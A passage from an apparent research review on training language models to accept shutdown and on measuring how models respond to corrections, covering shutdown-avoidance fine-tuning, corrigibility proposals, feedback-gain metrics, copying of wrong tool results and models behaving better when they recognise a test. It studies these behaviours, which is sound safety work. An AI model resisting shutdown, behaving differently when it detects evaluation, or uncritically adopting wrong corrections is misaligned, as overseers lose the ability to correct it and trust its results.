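Both results after training are well below 50%, so the models hadn't merely become more random. But Llama also became reluctant to influence the shutdown when doing so had no downside or improved its score in every case, so it had partly learned to avoid such options altogether. The comparison also uses the original models rather than copies given the same amount of ordinary training.

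No training prompt required a model to obey a stop order, so the improvement came from practice on a related choice. This is an encouraging sign that the training can transfer, but the models were only picking options from a list, so the result doesn't show whether the training would make a working agent stop when told to.

Fine-tuning experiments of this kind seem rare. The newer version of the paper names only three proposals for accepting shutdown with experimental support. The other two are Orseau and Armstrong's, which concerns simpler agents, and Hudson's, which used prompts to test language models.

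Thorstad argues that indifference to running time sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a model can write a policy memo that scores 7 in a short run or 10 in a long one. A model that chooses between them at random averages 8.5 instead of 10, and the loss grows with the value of the extra time. The measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best result for the run length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and cite Thornley's argument that such agents can still be useful when the length of a run is uncertain, but they haven't tested it.

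Hudson raises a different objection, that an agent of this kind plans for each possible length as if it were certain, and so may give too much weight to a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order.

### Making correction the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training a model so that its one overriding goal is to help a designated person understand, guide and correct it. The model would protect itself only to stay useful to that person, so an order to shut down would remove its reason to protect itself. They also suggest that the goal could reinforce itself, because a model that wants to be correctable has a reason to become more so.

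One research plan is to fine-tune models on examples of corrigible behaviour, use reinforcement learning with simulated overseers, and test models of different sizes. One test would check whether a model follows a new instruction that conflicts with an earlier one. The plan has no experimental results yet.

The plan also risks producing a model that obeys harmful orders. In one of the training examples Potham and Harms wrote, a model counts as not corrigible because it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. They would rely on separate technical limits to block certain harmful actions no matter who orders them, and on rules about who may direct such a model.

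## How can responsiveness to correction be measured?

Researchers measure responsiveness by comparing what a model does after a valid correction with what it would have done without one. This comparison is easy to get wrong because a model may improve just by trying again, without using the correction.

### How much comes from trying again?

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen open models up to ten attempts at each problem. After a wrong answer, the model tried again with no feedback, with feedback it wrote itself, or with comments from a teacher model. The table gives the rise in accuracy between the first and tenth attempts, in percentage points.

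| Problems | Trying again | Own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Visual puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Trying again produced about half of the improvement seen with the best teacher. A study that reported only the last column would make feedback look roughly twice as useful as it was. Even the remaining half slightly overstates the benefit of feedback, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

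In a test of whether models use explanations, researchers should tell the model that it failed both in the run with an explanation and in the comparison run, because that verdict alone can improve results. Yen and colleagues found that on coding problems, a bare "failed" raised Sonnet 4.6's success 17 to 26 points above that of independent attempts, but changed the results of two other models by at most 3.3 points.

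Measuring how much a model gains from extra independent attempts can't replace measuring how much it gains from feedback. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, Yen and colleagues found almost no relation between the two gains (a rank correlation of −0.08).

### Raw gain and normalised gain

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise each faulty answer twice, once with a user's feedback and once without. Gemini 3 Flash made 2,000 faulty versions of o3's answers to 500 hard questions by planting four kinds of errors. It also wrote a short complaint about each version, like one a user might type. In one example, the error turns a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account.

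Gemini 3 Flash (the "large" model) and Qwen3-8B (the "small" one) revised the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision fixed the error. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from recorded conversations. There are two common ways to express the results:

raw gain = success with feedback − success without feedback

normalised gain = raw gain / (1 − success without feedback)

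Normalised gain is roughly the share of remaining failures that the feedback repaired.

| Errors and model | Without feedback | With feedback | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points | 68% |
| Planted, small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points | 61% |
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 19 points | 63% |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 27 points | 36% |

(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead. That makes the raw gain 31.6 points and the normalised gain 62%, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

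The small model gained 35.2 points from feedback on planted errors, almost four times the large model's raw gain, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit far more. But the large model had only 13.7 points left to gain, and its normalised gain was slightly higher than the small model's. With real feedback, the large model's lead in normalised gain is much wider.

Raw gain better shows whether feedback is worth a user's time. Normalised gain measures responsiveness more closely, but it becomes unstable near the top of the scale, where a rise from 98% to 99% counts as a 50% gain because it halves the errors. It also compares models on different failures, and the few that a strong model has are probably the hardest.

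The two measures sometimes agree. In a smaller test on about 400 planted errors, GPT-OSS-20B fixed 48.5% without feedback and 54.7% with it, a normalised gain of 12%. It started close to the small model's level but gained much less by both measures.

The measured gain depends on the baseline as well as the formula. Cupiał and colleagues calculate normalised gain from the first attempt, so their figure includes the benefit of trying again. On olympiad mathematics, their averages give a normalised gain of about 48% with the best teacher, but only about 30% when measured from the accuracy that models reached by just trying again.

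Both measures also hide revisions that made things worse. In 215 of the 1,000 cases, the large model fixed the problem with real feedback but not without it. Its net gain was about 190 cases, so in roughly 25 others it must have fixed the problem only without feedback.

*Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) shows how two methods can reach nearly the same score in different ways. A model started with 124 right answers out of 200. With full feedback, it repaired five wrong answers but made three right ones wrong, for a total of 126. With filtered feedback, it repaired one and made none wrong, for a total of 125. These counts are too small to show which method is better, but reporting repairs and new errors separately takes no extra work.

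Researchers can compare models on the same failures by giving them the same draft. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, did this with tasks such as writing a passage of an exact length that includes certain phrases. A program listed every remaining fault after each of up to eight revisions. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met all the requirements 84.6% of the time, while Qwen3 14B met them 15.8% of the time. The quality of the first draft can't explain the gap, though skill at counting words may explain some of it.

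Jiang and colleagues also kept the draft fixed and varied the correction, asking the model to add or remove different numbers of words. A perfectly responsive model would change the length by exactly the amount requested. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request they tried between removing ten words and adding twenty. Corrective gain, which measures how much a failure changes the probability of repeating a tool call, can detect an effect too small to change the answer.

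The strongest models score close to 100% on these tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 99.0%), so harder tests would be needed to tell them apart.

### When the correction is wrong

The measures above don't penalise a model for following wrong corrections. A fair test has to cover four situations.

| | Correction is right | Correction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model was right** | Keep the answer | Keep the answer |
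| **Model was wrong** | Adopt the correction | Reject both answers and say so |

Most tests of feedback cover only the bottom left of this table. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) covers all of it for tool results, using 542 factual questions with short, verified answers. A model must first give its best guess from memory, which the researchers check against the verified answer. It then sees the same question with a tool result that the researchers chose and know to be right or wrong. The wrong results are plausible, such as a different person or date.

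One study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of which had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. When their own answer was wrong and the tool's was right, those four adopted the tool's answer 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When their own answer was right and the tool's was wrong, they kept their own only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer 78.4% to 86.0% of the time.

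A program that always copied the tool would adopt 100% of the correct results and keep none of its own right answers, for an average of 50%. The four models average between 48% and 55%, so they're hardly better than that program at distinguishing correct results from wrong ones. Annotators also read 120 of the models' responses to wrong tool results and found none that mentioned a disagreement.

Copying the tool may still be sensible outside the test. In one run, Llama's remembered answer was right on about 30% of the questions. Suppose a real tool is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of Llama's. The tool alone is then right in 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of cases, and Llama alone in 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%. Based on those rates alone, a model should nearly always choose the tool. *MemToC* therefore measures whether a model can recognise the rare cases where only its own answer is right,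 not whether copying the tool is a bad habit overall.

Varlamov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of right and wrong tool results, and tested them on questions they hadn't trained on. The table gives rates before and after. (The "after" rates cover a slightly different set of questions.)

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted a correct result | Declined to answer after a tool error |
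|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 31.6% | 93.1% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2% → 26.9% | 86.3% → 91.8% | 99.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% → 3.3% | 91.8% → 97.7% | 80.6% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9% → 53.4% | 86.0% → 57.9% | 73.9% → 16.2% |

After the same practice, which included wrong corrections, Llama and Gemma became better at rejecting wrong results and still accepted correct ones. Qwen became more likely to accept any result, whether right or wrong, and Mistral became less likely to.

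A single score would hide this. If we average the first two columns, Llama and Mistral both improve by about seven points, although Mistral now ignores many correct results. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) avoids this problem by using signal detection theory to separate how readily a model agrees from how well it distinguishes good cases from bad. The paper concerns people who ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Training on examples that included validation-seeking users made a model side with people more often, whether or not they were at fault, but didn't make it worse at distinguishing the two groups.

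*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without giving new information, and how often it fixes a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Reporting both rates can reveal when a model has learned to resist all objections, including those supported by evidence.

The wording of a test also affects the results. Across three versions of the instructions, each *MemToC* model's rate of keeping its right answers varied by 7 to 15 points, enough to reverse some rankings. Removing the statement that the tool couldn't be called again made Llama 9.3 points less likely to adopt correct results, although the statement gave no information about the tool's reliability. Small differences between models on one version of a test therefore mean little.

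### Intervention curves

For image classifiers that predict concepts, researchers usually draw an intervention curve, which plots accuracy against the number of concepts an expert has corrected. Unlike a language model, a classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so trying again without a correction can't raise its accuracy.

When accuracy is plotted against the number of corrections, the starting point is the model's accuracy without help. The slope shows how much each further correction adds, and the end point shows how well the model does when every concept is right. Shin and colleagues used artificial data to test what affects each part. With very noisy inputs, the model started with more errors and needed 17 corrections to halve them, compared with two under moderate noise. Hiding half of the relevant concepts mainly affected the end point, leaving an error of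 about 13% after every available correction. Training can't supply information that the concepts leave out, so a poor end point doesn't prove that a model ignores corrections.

How quickly corrections reduce a model's error depends on how the concepts to correct are chosen. On the bird photographs, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they chose concepts at random, but only 12 when they chose the concepts the model predicted with the least confidence.

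The order of corrections can determine whether they help. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. Correcting its most influential concepts first raised its score steeply for about five corrections. Correcting more than two concepts in random order lowered the score below its uncorrected level. Some concepts are calculated from others, so a corrected tumour measurement can contradict a percentage change that is still uncorrected.

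An average curve can also hide harmful steps like those Verghese and colleagues found. They tested only a sample of random orders, and 50 concepts allow 2⁵⁰ different sets of corrections, so the worst case may be worse than any they saw.

Some researchers summarize the curve by the area under it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports this area along with accuracy at particular points. The area alone would be misleading. A model whose accuracy stays at 80% however many concepts the expert corrects has the same area as one that climbs steadily from 60% to 100%, but only the second responds to corrections.

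Plotting a second curve using deliberately wrong corrections, as in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, makes the test more convincing because a bypass should flatten both curves. Bounded intervenability adds a minimum accuracy that the curve should stay above.

Similar curves for language models plot accuracy against rounds of feedback, and usually rise fastest at the start. In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the second attempt accounted for 31% to 58% of the total improvement over ten attempts. These curves should be compared with curves for repeated attempts without feedback, because some of the improvement comes from the extra attempts alone.

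### An experiment that would test the claim

The direct test of whether practice with correction matters compares two copies of one model that get equal training and write about the same amount of text during it. One copy receives informative corrections through a single channel, such as user messages. The control copy also gets several attempts, but the messages between them contain no useful information. If the control had only one attempt, the practised copy might do better only because it had learned to try something new after a failure.

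Researchers would then test both copies on new problems through the practised channel and through one that neither copy had practised, such as tool results. In each channel, the copies would face valid corrections, invalid corrections and a plain request to try again. The effect of practice is a difference between two differences:

effect = (practised copy's success with corrections − its success when trying again) − (the same difference for the control copy)

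Suppose the control copy solves 40% of problems by trying again and 55% with corrections. If the practised copy solves 40% and 70%, practice has added 15 points to the effect of a correction. If it solves 50% and 65%, practice has added nothing to that effect, although its final score is 10 points higher than the control's.

The weak form of the claim predicts a positive effect in the practised channel. The strong form predicts that the control copy gains nothing from corrections, but this is hard to test with a model whose earlier training is secret. Inventing a new channel would help, because no copy could have been trained on it before the experiment. The result in the unpractised channel would show whether practice transfers, and the invalid corrections would show whether the practised copy had just learned to agree.

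Existing studies contain most of the parts, but not together.

| Study | Control copy without corrections in training | Plain retry or bare verdict in the test | Wrong corrections in the test | Unpractised channel in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Park and colleagues (robots) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
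| Varlamov and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The study by Klissarov and colleagues is rated "partly" because it also tested the model on tasks without a teacher. Varlamov and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the originals, not with copies given equal training, but they did test other ways of presenting the same kind of conflict. Training on questions that shared no material with *MemToC* helped Gemma keep 4.6 points more of its right answers on *MemToC* but did not clearly help Llama.

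Li and colleagues come closest for language models, but their study lacks a second channel, and its control copy never practised making several attempts. *DeFAb* (2026) describes a planned comparison that would fill part of this gap. The models, including a base model and three trained on verified revisions, would each get one revision, with feedback in one condition and without it in the other. The paper hasn't reported results for it yet.

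### Corrections that give away the answer

A model can improve by copying an answer out of the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked how much this matters by making the feedback less informative. The small model's success rose by 31.6 points when the feedback explained how to fix a planted error, by 16.7 points when it only identified the problem, and by 10.3 points when it only indicated that something was wrong. So about half of the benefit depended on being told the solution.

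Whether a correction in a test should contain the answer depends on the test's purpose. A user who writes "it's Tuesday, not Thursday" wants the model to copy the answer, so a test of that ability can include it. A test of whether a model can reason from a hint has to leave the answer out.

Leaks can add up over a conversation. Cupiał and colleagues found that at most 5% of teachers' comments revealed the solution. If each comment had an independent 5% chance of revealing it, a conversation with nine comments would have a 37% chance of at least one leak. Researchers should therefore report leaks per conversation as well as per comment.

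### Simulated users and recognisable tests

Simulated users make large experiments affordable, but they tend to complain about clear errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected real feedback, a model classified only 47.9% of it as relevant to other people with the same question. They left out the rest, which was often a matter of taste, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Even with this filtered feedback, which is tidier than what models receive in use, the small model repaired a much smaller share of failures than it did with simulated feedback.

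*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how research agents revise reports, had people check whether simulated comments were natural, specific to the draft and possible to act on. These checks can show that each comment is believable, but not that real users would send the same mix of comments or object at the same moments.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Fixed scenarios can end up in training data, so Biyani and colleagues built *ShutdownMod* to turn fresh recordings into tests. In an experiment on practice, the practised copy has also already seen many conversations with a simulated user, so it may do well on a test that looks the same only because the format is familiar. Testing with real users' messages, or at least a differently written simulator, would reduce this advantage.

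### Judges that miss the correction

Many studies ask a language model to judge which of two revisions is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this method on cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. The judge preferred the fixed version 54.6% of the time for the large model's revisions of planted errors, and 34% of the time with real feedback. It seems to have favoured revisions with better style, which the models tended to produce when no feedback directed them to a particular error. A study that relied on this judge could conclude that feedback makes answers worse.

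The 34% figure may make the problem look worse than it is, because it depends on another automatic judgement about which revisions fixed the error. That judgement agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but much less on real feedback (0.24). The success rates for real feedback in the earlier table depend on the same judgement, so they are much less certain than those for planted errors.

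Programs that check answers, like those in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, avoid this kind of mistake, but they work only where a rule can define success. For open-ended writing, it's safer to ask a judge whether a particular fault is gone than to ask which answer it prefers. It's also safer to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.
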